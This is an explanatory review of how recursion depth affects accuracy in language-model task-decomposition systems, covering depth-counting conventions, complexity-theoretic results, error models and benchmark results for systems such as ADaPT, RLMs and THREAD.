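# How recursion depth affects accuracy in language-model decomposition systems

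## What recursion depth means and how it is counted

A decomposition system is a program in which a language model splits a task into parts and passes them to further model calls. Each of those calls may answer its part directly or split it again. Recursion depth is the number of times work passes from one call down to another. Researchers have built such systems since about 2022, mostly for long sequences of actions, such as running an errand in a simulated house, and for questions about texts too long for a model to read at once.

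A language model works from a single stretch of text, its context window, which holds the instructions, the source material and the model's own working. The window has a fixed size, and answers tend to get worse well before it is full. Splitting a task lets each call start with a short, clean context, but one call has to write the instructions for the next and use the result, and either step can go wrong. An extra level of splitting can therefore raise or lower accuracy, so its effect has to be measured. The published measurements are hard to compare, partly because researchers start counting levels at different numbers.

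### A task split twice

*ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) presents ADaPT, a system that splits a task only after a direct attempt has failed. The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The agent first tries the whole task and fails, so the system divides it into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. Cleaning and placing the mug are easy enough to do directly. Finding one may not be, since it could be anywhere, so the system splits that step into smaller ones.

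```
put a clean mug on the desk          root
├── find a mug
│   ├── look on the countertop       leaf
│   └── look in the cabinet          leaf
├── clean the mug                    leaf
└── put the mug on the desk          leaf
```

Each line represents one call. The root is the first call and is responsible for the final answer. A leaf is a call that does its part without delegating, and this tree has four. Breadth is the number of parts a call splits its task into, which is three at the root and two under "find a mug". Depth is the number of delegations along the longest path down from the root. Here, the root delegates "find a mug" to a second call, which delegates "look in the cabinet" to a third, so there are two delegation levels. If the root had done the whole errand itself, the depth would be zero. In practice, each call takes many actions in the house, one after another, but these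 happen within the call and don't add levels.

Breadth and depth together set the size of the tree. If every call above the leaves makes *b* parts, a tree with *d* delegation levels has *b*^*d* leaves and 1 + *b* + … + *b*^*d* total calls. With three parts per split, one level takes 4 calls, two levels take 13 and three take 40. Real trees are lopsided, like the six-call tree above, and they can be very large without being deep. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system (an RLM) that stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment and lets the model write code that calls models on pieces of it. A loop in that code can launch hundreds of calls at the same level. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, correct runs on one of the paper's benchmarks averaged about 500 sub-calls, all one level below the root.

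"Recursive" also describes neural networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to their own output, as in *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026). This is a different sense of the word because no call in these networks hands work to another call.

Recursion depth matters to AI oversight because one well-known ideal of human judgment depends on it. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2016) imagined a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. Christiano offered this as the best precise definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment". The idea later appeared in discussions of iterated amplification, a proposal for aligning AI with human intentions, as Pace notes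 in a reference entry of the same title. Christiano was unsure about versions that could be built, which would use a trained predictor in place of the perfect copy. They might be less capable than the predictor itself, and they might stop reflecting the person's judgment. The systems that researchers have measured are far shallower than the ideal. Zhang and colleagues test at most three levels. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) covers limits from 1 to 3, with 1 as the default, and the default limit in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) is 3. Such experiments can show whether the first few levels help when language models do the consulting, but not what an unlimited tree of careful people would conclude.

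### Permitted, used and task nesting depth

Researchers use "depth" for three quantities that can differ. Permitted depth is the largest number of delegation levels the experimenter allows. Used depth is the number a run reaches. Task nesting depth is a property of the task and does not depend on the solver. For example, a recipe whose ingredients have their own recipes is nested more deeply than one made from raw materials.

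One of the ADaPT experiments reports all three depths. The tasks were to craft items from the game Minecraft, and Prasad and colleagues allowed a maximum depth of 4. Their count starts at 1 for a system that never delegates, so this maximum is three delegation levels. The average depth ADaPT needed to succeed was 1.9 on their scale for recipes nested two deep and 2.8 for recipes nested three deep, which is 0.9 and 1.8 delegation levels. For the simpler recipes, "the depth" could therefore be 3 (the maximum allowed), 0.9 (the average used) or 2 (the nesting of the recipe). Used depth was about one below nesting depth in both groups, presumably because a single call could often craft one layer of a recipe without help.

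A run may use fewer levels of recursion than it is permitted, because the model, or a test built into the system, decides whether to delegate. When Zhang and colleagues permit more than one level, the RLM prompts describe two functions the model can call from its code. One sends a question to a plain model. The other starts a complete new RLM with its own programming session, and the instructions recommend it for parts that themselves need chunking or several steps of reasoning. At the permitted limit, the second function silently does the same as the first. The model doesn't have to use either function, so a run permitted three levels may use one or none.

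If accuracy is the same at permitted depths of 2 and 3, a third level may neither help nor hurt, or hardly any runs may have reached it, in which case the experiment has in effect compared a system with itself. Zhang and colleagues report the number of sub-calls only for runs with one permitted level, so their scores at two and three levels are best read as the effect of allowing deeper recursion, whether or not the model used it. However, the prompt includes instructions for the second function only when the model may go deeper than one level. Raising the limit above one therefore also lengthens the prompt, which could change the score by itself.

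What happens with no limit at all? *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) has figures for DOLORES, an agent that can call itself as often as it likes. Across 14,148 runs with three models, the mean of the deepest level reached was 2.9. Only 12 runs went past 10, and one of the models, Qwen3-32B, never went past 7. For this agent a permitted depth of 10 and a permitted depth of 1,000 would be almost the same experiment. (Its developers do not specify whether the root counts as 0 or 1, so the mean is either 2.9 or 1.9 delegation levels.)

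The opposite mistake is to treat used depth as if the experimenter had chosen it. A system that splits only after failure will go deeper on harder tasks. ADaPT used more levels on recipes nested three deep than on recipes nested two deep, and it also succeeded less often on the three-deep recipes. Someone who looked only at used depth might blame the extra splitting for the lower success rate, which was due to the harder recipes. In a depth ablation, which avoids this mistake, the experimenter changes the permitted depth, keeps the tasks and the rest of the system as fixed as possible, and compares scores. The experimenter also has to check the run logs to see whether the system ever used the extra depth.

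### Converting published depths

Much of the evidence on depth comes from two other papers, which count it in different ways. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeats part of the RLM experiments with other models and keeps the RLM numbering. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves theorems about what such systems can compute in principle. It defines depth as the size of the stack, which includes the context now in use and every context waiting for a call to return. A root that makes no calls is a stack of one, so depth 1 in this paper means no recursion.

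The table converts each count to delegation levels. An RLM stores its prompt in a REPL, an interactive programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables.

| Work | Lowest depth in its own count | Conversion | Range in delegation levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues (ADaPT) | 1: the model attempts the task directly and never splits it | Subtract one | 0 to 2, and 3 for the main crafting test |
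| Zhang and colleagues (RLM) | 0: a REPL without sub-calls | Number stands | 0 to 3 |
| Wang (RLM replication) | 1: a REPL with sub-calls to plain models | Number stands | 1 and 2 |
| Yang and colleagues (theory) | 1: a single context, no recursive calls | Subtract one | Any number |
| *When to Use Subagents* | 1: subagents that cannot create subagents of their own | Number stands | 1 to 3 |

ADaPT at depth 3 therefore has the same number of delegation levels as an RLM at depth 2, while ADaPT at depth 1 has one fewer than an RLM at depth 1.

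In their introduction, Yang and colleagues use "depth 1" loosely to mean recursion to a constant depth. This conflicts with the count in their theorems, which the table follows. They also define a broader class of systems in which a controlling program can query a plain model without adding to the depth, because only nested runs of such programs count. By that definition, an RLM whose sub-calls all go to plain models would still have depth 1, even though it delegates. Subtracting one is safe for their basic model, where every question handed down opens a new context on the stack.

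A plain model without a REPL is a separate baseline, not level zero of an RLM. The plain model has the entire prompt in its context window, while the root of an RLM at level zero sees only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening characters, and must write code to read the rest. Moving from one to the other is a large change, but it involves no delegation. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions about collections of 1,000 documents. The model alone scored 0 because the documents did not fit in its window; with a REPL and no sub-calls, it got 88% right. On a shorter task that does fit, the same change lowered its score from 44 to 36. Counting the plain model as level zero would wrongly attribute both the gain and the loss to recursion.

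This limits what Wang's experiments can show. They compare a plain model with RLMs at depths 1 and 2 but include no REPL without sub-calls, so the step from the plain model to depth 1 adds both the REPL and the first level of delegation. Only the step from depth 1 to depth 2 isolates the effect of adding a level. ADaPT avoids this problem because its plain baseline is also its level zero, which uses the same model and the same instructions for acting but no planner.

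Systems with the same number of levels can still differ in other ways, including which models they use. In the GPT-5 experiments on RLMs, the root was GPT-5 and the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the first delegation level also introduced a weaker model. ADaPT uses one model for everything by default. The conversion puts the counts on one scale, but accuracy comparisons are still safest within a single study.

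### The benchmarks

In three of the main benchmarks, an agent takes actions and is scored by the share of tasks it completes. ALFWorld is a simulated household that the agent explores through text commands. It has six types of task, including the clean mug task. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy something that fits a request, such as a grey sectional sofa under $300 with fast delivery. Prasad and colleagues built the third, TextCraft, for their own study. In it, the agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes whose ingredients may need crafting first. The recipes are nested two to four levels deep, but only 11 tasks reach four levels, too few to analyze separately. Because the nesting is known in advance, researchers can directly compare a task's structure with the depth a system uses on it.

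The other five benchmarks consist of questions about long inputs and differ in how fast the work of answering grows with input length.

- S-NIAH, short for "single needle in a haystack", hides one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text. However long the text gets, there is still only one thing to find.
- OOLONG, in the version that RLM researchers use, presents a long list of general-knowledge questions and asks, for example, whether questions about numbers outnumber questions about concepts. The list carries no labels, so the system has to classify nearly every line, and the work grows in proportion to the length.
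- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same data for 20 harder queries that Zhang and colleagues wrote, each asking for every pair of users who meet some condition. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. The score, F1, penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions whose answers require facts from several documents. In the RLM experiments each question comes with 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
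- LongBench-v2 CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software repositories, which range from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.

A task can have a long input without being nested. OOLONG needs only one level of delegation, because sub-calls can label batches of lines and code can then count the labels. The same is true of at least some OOLONG-Pairs queries. In one run that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3-Coder labelled the entries in batches of 100 through sub-calls and then assembled the pairs with an ordinary loop. A second level may still change the score, for instance by giving a sub-call its own REPL, but these tasks do not require a second level in the way that a recipe inside a recipe might.

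## What theory says a further level can gain and lose

More levels of delegation let a system solve harder problems if no call makes a mistake, and the gain is very large when depth is unlimited. If calls can make mistakes, accuracy may rise for a level or two and then fall.

### Depth when nothing goes wrong

Yang and colleagues reduce a decomposition system to a stack of separate contexts and two operations. A *call* pauses the current context and puts a new one, containing only the question for the sub-call, on top of the stack. A *return* removes the top context and adds only its answer to the context below. The model reads only the top context. Paused contexts can sit in ordinary storage, so the limit that matters is the length of the longest single context.

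The main results compare which yes-or-no problems such a system can solve at different depths, classifying the problems by the resources an ordinary computer would need. They assume that the context length is polynomial in the input length, so for an input of n tokens it may grow like n² or n³, for example.

| Delegation levels | Problems within reach | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Problems solvable in a polynomial number of steps |
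| Any fixed number, from one up | PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| No limit | EXPTIME | Problems solvable in an exponential number of steps |

Each class includes the one above it. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, and most researchers believe that PSPACE is too. Deciding who can force a win in Go, on a board of any size, is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME.

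Without delegation, nothing leaves the context, so every reasoning step uses up part of it. A context of polynomial length has room for only a polynomial number of steps, so the system can solve only problems in P.

One level removes that limit. In the proof, the root does almost nothing except open sub-calls. A sub-call simulates a computer step by step until its context is nearly full, then returns the computer's current memory in compact form. The root passes this to a fresh sub-call, which continues the simulation. This can go on for any number of steps, provided the memory fits in a context. A single model that periodically summarizes its own history and discards the rest can do the same, and Yang and colleagues prove that no method of managing a single context does better. Adding more levels doesn't do better either, as long as the number is fixed, because an ordinary computer could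 run the whole system by storing the stack, and a fixed number of contexts of polynomial size takes only polynomial memory.

With unlimited depth, the system can work backwards through the steps of a computation. To find the state after step *t*, a call needs only a few facts about step *t* − 1, so it asks sub-calls for them, and those ask about step *t* − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context holds the input, a step number and a position in memory. Even an exponentially large step number takes few digits to write, so short contexts can cover an exponentially long computation. EXPTIME is also the upper limit, because only exponentially many different questions are short enough to fit in a context of limited length, and an ordinary computer could fill in a table of all the answers in exponential time. More elaborate controlling programs don't raise this limit.

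The stack in this proof grows about as deep as the number of steps in the computation, and unless the system saves and reuses answers, the bound on the number of calls quadruples with every simulated step. Real systems recurse far less deeply, even those with no depth limit, such as DOLORES. Experiments that permit one, two or three levels all belong in the middle row of the table, where the theory gives the second and third levels no advantage over the first. Those extra levels may still help in practice, because the classes don't account for accuracy or the amount of computation used.

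The theorems also assume that the context is at least as long as the input, so they don't directly cover benchmarks such as BrowseComp-Plus, where the input is far longer than the window. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text a call has to read, so on a task like finding a needle in a haystack, access to the text is the bottleneck. An RLM avoids this bottleneck because its prompt stays outside the context.

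A larger gap between the theory and real systems is that the proofs assume every step is exact. They construct a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with the simulated computer's rules in its weights, perfect arithmetic and no randomness. They show that such a network exists but not that training would find it, although Yang and colleagues did train small models to recurse. If each call has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a run of 10,000 calls finishes without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Yang and colleagues accept that errors may build up with depth, but reply that one long chain of reasoning has the same problem and that returning from a call at least discards the faulty working. The parent call still receives the wrong answer, though.

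### A worked example with errors

This example is the writer's own, with numbers chosen for simplicity rather than measured. Suppose a system halves a task *d* times, solves the 2^*d* pieces and merges the results pair by pair. The final answer is right only if every piece and every merge is right. Each split, together with its merge, succeeds with probability *m*. A call working on a fraction *s* of the task succeeds with probability exp(−2*s*²), so for small pieces the chance of failure grows with the square of the size.

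At depth *d*, each piece succeeds with probability exp(−2/4^*d*), and all 2^*d* of them succeed with probability exp(−2/2^*d*). The tree contains 2^*d* − 1 splits. Accuracy is therefore

```
A(d) = m^(2^d − 1) × exp(−2 / 2^d)
```

| Success of each split and merge | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.7 | 0.14 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| m = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.33 | **0.44** | 0.37 | 0.18 |
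| m = 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.57 | **0.68** | 0.65 |

When *m* is 0.9, the third level still makes the pieces easier, which raises the chance of getting all of them right from 61% to 78%. But it also adds four merges, and the chance that all four succeed is only 66%, so overall accuracy falls.

Each further level requires much more reliable merging than the one before. The first level helps if *m* is above 0.37, the second if it is above 0.78, the third above 0.94 and the fourth above 0.984. Whatever the difficulty of the task, the first threshold is the square root of the accuracy without splitting. If a model gets 81% right without splitting, one level helps only if splits and merges succeed more than 90% of the time, and a second helps only if they succeed more than 97% of the time.

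The gain depends entirely on the exponent growing with the square of a piece's size. If the exponent grew only in proportion to size, a piece would succeed with probability exp(−2*s*). Halving the task would then produce two pieces with half the exponent each, so the chance of getting every piece right would stay at exp(−2), or 0.14, at any depth. Further levels would only add merges that could fail. With *m* at 0.9, accuracy would fall from 0.14 to 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06 over three levels.

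### Does failure grow faster than length?

There is good evidence that accuracy can fall faster than exponentially as a task gets longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet. If each step failed independently at a fixed rate, accuracy would decay exponentially, with an exponent proportional to length. Accuracy fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task that they fitted. They tried four alternative curves, including one whose exponent grows with the square of length. All four fit about equally well, but the squared one was never the best, so the square is a convenient choice and not an established law. These tasks have long outputs, and models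 may fail differently when they read long documents.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent that works through a chain of steps and keeps everything from earlier steps in its context. If the failure rate rises steadily as the context fills, the losses over the whole chain grow roughly with the square of its length. Handing over to a fresh agent resets the context, but the handover note leaves things out.

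Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger. They chose plausible values for the error rates: the agent fails on about 1% of transactions when its context is fresh and on 19% by the hundredth transaction, and each handover adds about a 2% chance of failure. On ledgers of up to 21 transactions, a single agent does better than a chain of agents that handle one transaction each. On longer ledgers the chain does better, and a chain whose agents handle four or five transactions each does better still. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent hardly depends on the task's total length. Similarly, in the halving example, doubling the task's length adds exactly one level to the best depth and leaves the pieces the same size.

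Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context filled and how much a handover hurt performance, and calculated that splitting should start to help at 10 steps. A chain of five-step agents beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the predicted rate each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't test the predicted crossover. They use "depth" to mean the number of steps in the chain, and their agents run one after another instead of nesting. The experiment supports splitting long tasks but doesn't show how many levels to use.

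They also prove that if failure doesn't depend on how full the context is, splitting never beats a single agent. Whether a model meets that condition can depend on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Splitting could therefore have done little to improve the arithmetic, though it might well have prevented the missing answer lines.

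Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, prove more generally that splitting outperforms a single model on all sufficiently long inputs if the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per chunk stays below some fixed bound. The second condition can fail when the split loses information. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, for example, each worker has to return its two smallest numbers. If each returns only its second smallest, even a perfect merge can't reliably recover the answer.

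Some designs rest on the proportional assumption, perhaps unintentionally. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) present λ-RLM, a version of the RLM in which fixed code does all the splitting and merging and the model works only on the leaves. They assume that a model's accuracy decays exponentially with prompt length. Under that assumption, splitting doesn't improve accuracy if every piece has to be right, even with perfect merges. It can still help when the text doesn't fit in the context window or when only a few pieces matter.

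### Other routes to a best depth

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examines how many of the facts found at the leaves of a tree survive to the root. Each agent passes on only some of the facts it receives, and the share falls as it receives more. The paper models this decline as a power law. An agent lower down loses less because it handles fewer facts, but those facts must then survive another agent. Under the power law, these two effects cancel exactly, leaving a fixed loss for every level. The paper estimates that each added level keeps only 54% of the facts.

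That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Most of the estimated loss is based on records of a research agent that, when a search returned a single result, mentioned it in its next turn only 57% of the time. A result counts as lost even if the agent sensibly ignored it as irrelevant, as He acknowledges. He also assumes that this rate applies at every level of a tree, although a sub-call's whole report is quite different from a search result.

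In this model, depth helps by keeping errors out of the root's context. An error in a sub-call's context disappears when the sub-call ends, while one in the root's context stays for the rest of the run. A deeper tree gives the root fewer items to read and so fewer chances to absorb an error. Weighing this benefit against the lost facts, He finds that the best depth is one delegation level for a typical coding-agent session and two for the largest 1% or so. (He counts tiers of agents, including the root, so his figures are two and three.) With a 2% error rate per item, the best depth is only eight levels even for ten quadrillion facts. The exact optimum deserves little weight, because the formula treats a single wrong item in the root's context as total failure, which He calls too harsh.

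An intermediate depth can be best even when merging results adds no error. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat reasoning as a series of choices within a single context. Their bound on the error of one choice grows as a power of the number of options, with an exponent that depends on how complex the inputs are. With 64 possible answers and an exponent of two thirds, choosing directly gives a relative error of 16. Two choices among eight options give 8, three among four give 7.6, and six among two give 9.5. Beyond a certain point, further splitting increases the total error because it adds more choices while making each one only slightly easier.

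### Where real systems differ

The worked example treats errors as independent, but *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a wrong step makes the next more likely to fail. If failures tend to occur together, a run that gets one piece right is more likely to get the others right too, and multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance of a perfect run. Correlated errors also make voting among several copies of a model less useful, since the copies often make the same mistake. Von Neumann's designs for reliable computers made from unreliable parts feed each component several copies of the same signal, so that good copies can outvote a bad one. The branches of a decomposition tree do different work, so no other branch can stand in for one that fails.

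The example also leaves out repair, in which a parent checks a result and can try again. Suppose *m* is 0.9 and a check catches half of the failed merges, never rejects a good one, and triggers one retry that is as reliable as the first attempt. The failure rate per merge then drops from 10% to 5.5%, which is just enough to move the best depth from two levels to three, where accuracy is 0.52.

Another simplification is that the task always splits in two, which ties the number of pieces to the number of levels. A real system can split a task into many pieces at once. If the root split the task into eight and combined the answers in one merge that also succeeded 90% of the time, accuracy would be 0.70, compared with 0.37 if three levels of halving produced the same eight pieces. Combining eight answers may well be harder than combining two, but when the merge just counts labels with code, a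 wide split at one level should be hard to beat.

Real tasks may not need every piece to be right. To find one hidden phrase, a system mainly needs the call whose input contains the phrase to detect it, and scores such as F1 give credit for partly correct answers. But a piece that is too hard for the model even in a short context stays too hard after more splitting. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert's decomposition of a financial task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 but the weaker GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6.

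With those qualifications, the worked example and the published models suggest what depth experiments should find:

- Accuracy should peak after a small number of levels, and the peak should come later in systems that split and merge more reliably, for instance because code does the merging.
- On tasks that a model already does well alone, even one level should hurt unless splits and merges almost never fail.
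- Longer inputs should favor more splitting where failure grows faster than length. Elsewhere, extra levels should only add cost and error, unless the input doesn't fit in the window.
- One wide split should beat several nested ones when the pieces don't depend on each other and the results are easy to combine.
- A stronger model could move the peak either way, because it can handle larger pieces directly but also merges more reliably. For chains of thought within a single context, Wu and colleagues found that the best length shrinks as models improve, according to a summary in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026).

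## Depth experiments on household, shopping and crafting tasks

Few researchers have varied the permitted depth of agents that act in an environment, and their results differ. ADaPT, tested in 2023 on GPT-3.5, succeeded more often with one level of delegation than with none, and more often still with two. A 2026 system built on a much stronger model also improved with one level, but allowing a second lowered its score at every setting. The two systems decide to split tasks at different moments, which probably explains part of the difference.

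### How ADaPT works

ADaPT has an executor, a planner and a controller. The executor is a language model that repeatedly writes a short thought, takes an action and reads the result, a style known as ReAct. Its prompt contains worked examples of basic skills, such as taking an object from a shelf or heating it in a microwave. It gets up to 20 rounds on a household or crafting task and 15 on a shopping task. At the end it writes either "task completed" or "task failed". The controller is ordinary code that acts on that report and never uses the environment's own score.

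After a reported failure, the controller calls the planner, which by default is the same language model with a different prompt. The planner writes about three to five short steps and a formula that joins them with AND or OR. Steps joined by AND must all succeed, in order, while only one of the steps joined by OR needs to succeed. The controller then repeats the procedure for each step, with a direct attempt, a report and, if the attempt failed, another plan. A step that fails at the maximum depth gets no further plan and counts as failed. Prasad and colleagues ask for short plans because a ten-step plan for an unexplored house would rest on guesses about where things are.

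The clean mug errand shows how this plays out. Suppose the mug is in a cabinet.

```
put a clean mug on the desk             fails   → plan: A AND B AND C
├── A. find and take the mug            fails   → plan: 1 OR 2 OR 3
│   ├── 1. take it from the countertop  fails
│   ├── 2. take it from the cabinet     succeeds, so A succeeds
│   └── 3. take it from the drawer      not needed
├── B. clean the mug in the sink        succeeds
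└── C. put the mug on the desk          succeeds, so the errand succeeds
```

"Find" is not one of the executor's basic skills, so step A is the most likely to need a second plan. Between steps, the controller passes on the last successful action, so the call that cleans the mug starts with the information that the agent has taken it. Alternatives joined by OR all start from the same information, and an executor gets no written feedback about earlier failures.

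This run needs two levels of delegation to succeed. With none, it would end on the first line. With one, it would end at step A, because the executor could not find the mug and the controller could not split the search.

### What happened when the cap rose

Prasad and colleagues ran ADaPT allowing zero, one or two levels of decomposition (1, 2 and 3 in their count) on development tasks separate from the test tasks. Success rose with each added level on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft. They call the first increase significant and attribute the second to sub-tasks that the model could not carry out directly.

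Other results on the same development tasks show the combined gain from the two steps. On ALFWorld, success rose from 38.4% with the executor alone to 58.3% with ADaPT at its usual two levels. On WebShop, it rose from 27.5% to 47.5%.

The samples are small, and Prasad and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. The ALFWorld development set has 60 games and the WebShop set has 40 requests, so one more successful purchase adds 2.5 points. Prasad and colleagues also report that ADaPT helps slightly more when WebShop's search pages list ten products instead of three, but the gains of 22.5 and 20 points differ by a single request. A combined gain of 20 points is hard to attribute to luck, but the part due to the second level could be much less certain.

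The TextCraft ablation used development recipes, which were all nested two deep because those nested three or four deep went into the test set. ADaPT's successful runs on two-deep test recipes averaged only 0.9 levels of delegation, so fewer than half of them can have needed a second level. The ablation therefore can't show whether deeper delegation helps more on deeper recipes, the question TextCraft seems best suited to answer. It also stops at two levels, and although the test runs allowed three, there was no matching run limited to two for comparison.

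### Why another level could hardly hurt

ADaPT's design makes it hard for a higher depth cap to lower the score, because the cap matters only when a step at the lowest permitted level has failed. If AND joins that step to the others, the whole task would have failed anyway, so the extra level is used mostly in runs that were already going to fail. It can still do harm, for instance if the agent moves the wrong object while working on one of several alternatives, but few of the runs that use the extra level would have succeeded without it.

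In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, every extra level added splits and merges to every task. ADaPT also merges without a model, since code evaluates the AND/OR formula. Splitting only after a reported failure and merging in code should both increase the best depth, so a rise in accuracy through two levels fits the theory. ADaPT's weak point is its reliance on the executor's report, because a false "task completed" stops the splitting too early. This happened often on WebShop.

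A baseline called plan-and-execute writes one detailed plan at the start, without waiting for a failure, and gives each step to the same executor. In the mug example, its plan would list the countertop, cabinet and drawer alongside the cleaning and placing, so it has the same leaves as the tree above but only one level. The table compares it with ADaPT and three other methods on the test tasks. ADaPT could use two levels on ALFWorld and WebShop and three on TextCraft.

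| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: the executor alone | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan-and-execute: one detailed plan, always | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Try again: repeat the task, keep the best attempt | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion: repeat the task with written feedback | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Plan-and-execute, which splits every task once, did not improve the success rate on ALFWorld, raised it somewhat on TextCraft and nearly halved it on WebShop. One wide split is better than several nested ones only when the pieces are independent, and in these tasks each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one. Plan-and-execute also cannot recover when a step turns out to be too hard.

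Accuracy also depends on how well the executor handles the leaf tasks. When Prasad and colleagues gave the executor examples tailored to each type of household task, plan-and-execute rose to 63.4%, compared with 56.7% for ReAct and 79.8% for ADaPT. A fixed plan is less risky when the executor can manage larger steps. An executor given examples of only basic skills solved 3.3% of the ALFWorld development games on its own and 41.7% within ADaPT.

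### Is it the splitting or the extra calls?

ADaPT makes several attempts at a difficult task, and the extra attempts could raise its success rate even without splitting the task. Prasad and colleagues checked this in three ways. They allowed the ReAct baseline three times the usual number of actions. They included the "try again" baseline, which repeats the whole task and is scored on its best attempt. They also counted model calls and found that ADaPT used about as many as "try again" and Reflexion. ReAct and plan-and-execute often used fewer because they stopped making progress after a failure.

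Repeating the task scored 4.5 points higher than ReAct on ALFWorld and a few points lower on the other two benchmarks, so extra calls alone don't explain ADaPT's results. But the counts compare whole methods rather than one permitted level with two, and the second level's gain may come partly from the additional attempts it brings.

The WebShop result is the least certain of the three. With 100 test requests, a 12-point difference is less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. ADaPT also scored lower than Reflexion (60.0 against 64.2) on WebShop's other measure, which gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. It scored lower because a run that fails at an early step often ends without buying anything.

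ADaPT also helped models other than GPT-3.5. On TextCraft, it raised GPT-4's success rate by up to 37 points and the open-weight LLaMA-2 70B's by up to 15. LLaMA also benefited from a stronger planner. On the ALFWorld development games, it succeeded 20.4% of the time alone and 43.3% with plans from GPT-3.5. All of these models are long obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The interaction between the depth cap and the rule for splitting tasks is more likely to carry over to current systems.

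### THREAD: splitting before anything has failed

In *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a single model writes out its solution line by line and can hand off part of the work without a separate planner or a prior failure. To do so, it describes that part on one line and ends the line with an arrow. The program then pauses the parent's generation and starts a new call, a child thread, with that line as its task. The child can act in the environment and start children of its own. When it finishes, the program inserts its result after the arrow, and the parent continues from there.

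The parent therefore sees each result before it writes its next step. ADaPT's planner, by comparison, writes a whole plan before the agent tries any step, and the controller can only subdivide those steps afterwards. Every thread receives the same prompt, which shows worked examples from several levels of the tree. There are no other rules about when to split and no special procedure for handling errors.

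One household example in the prompt is to clean an apple and put it on a side table. The main thread hands off "find and take the apple" to a child, which goes through the likely places one at a time and hands off each check, such as whether there is an apple in the fridge. A third call opens the fridge, looks, and returns one sentence. The system uses these two levels of delegation from the start, even if the model could have found the apple without delegating.

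Schroeder and colleagues compared THREAD with ReAct, ADaPT and TDAG. TDAG generates a specialised agent for each part of a task and revises the remaining parts as results come in.

| System | TextCraft, GPT-3.5 | WebShop, GPT-3.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.5% | 37% | 53.7% | 87.3% |
| ADaPT | 52.5% | 44% | 82.1% | 91.0% |
| TDAG | 73.5% | 45% | not reported | not reported |
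| THREAD | 93.5% | 49% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

THREAD's scores on TextCraft were stable across five runs with GPT-3.5, averaging 93.7% with a standard error of 0.37. The standard error reflects only variation between runs on the same tasks at temperature zero, so it doesn't show how well the system would do on other tasks.

THREAD delegates more freely than ADaPT, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the TextCraft column to be read as a ranking by depth. THREAD splits a task before a failure, while ADaPT splits it after one. A THREAD parent can also change course after every result. The prompts differ too. THREAD's TextCraft example gives a complete procedure, much of it written as code with named variables: find the recipe, divide the number of items needed by the number each crafting step yields, round up, multiply the ingredients by the result, and repeat for any ingredient that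 the agent can't pick up directly. A model that copies this procedure faithfully will recurse as deeply as the recipe requires, but it will also count the ingredients correctly, which could matter just as much.

Schroeder and colleagues' results show how much a prompt can affect accuracy. When they replaced the examples for each type of household task with general ones, GPT-3.5 still scored 95.5% on ALFWorld, but the small open-weight model CodeLlama-7b fell from 91.0% to 61.9%. The mechanism was the same in both cases, so the examples alone account for the 29-point drop, which is larger than most of the gaps between systems in the table.

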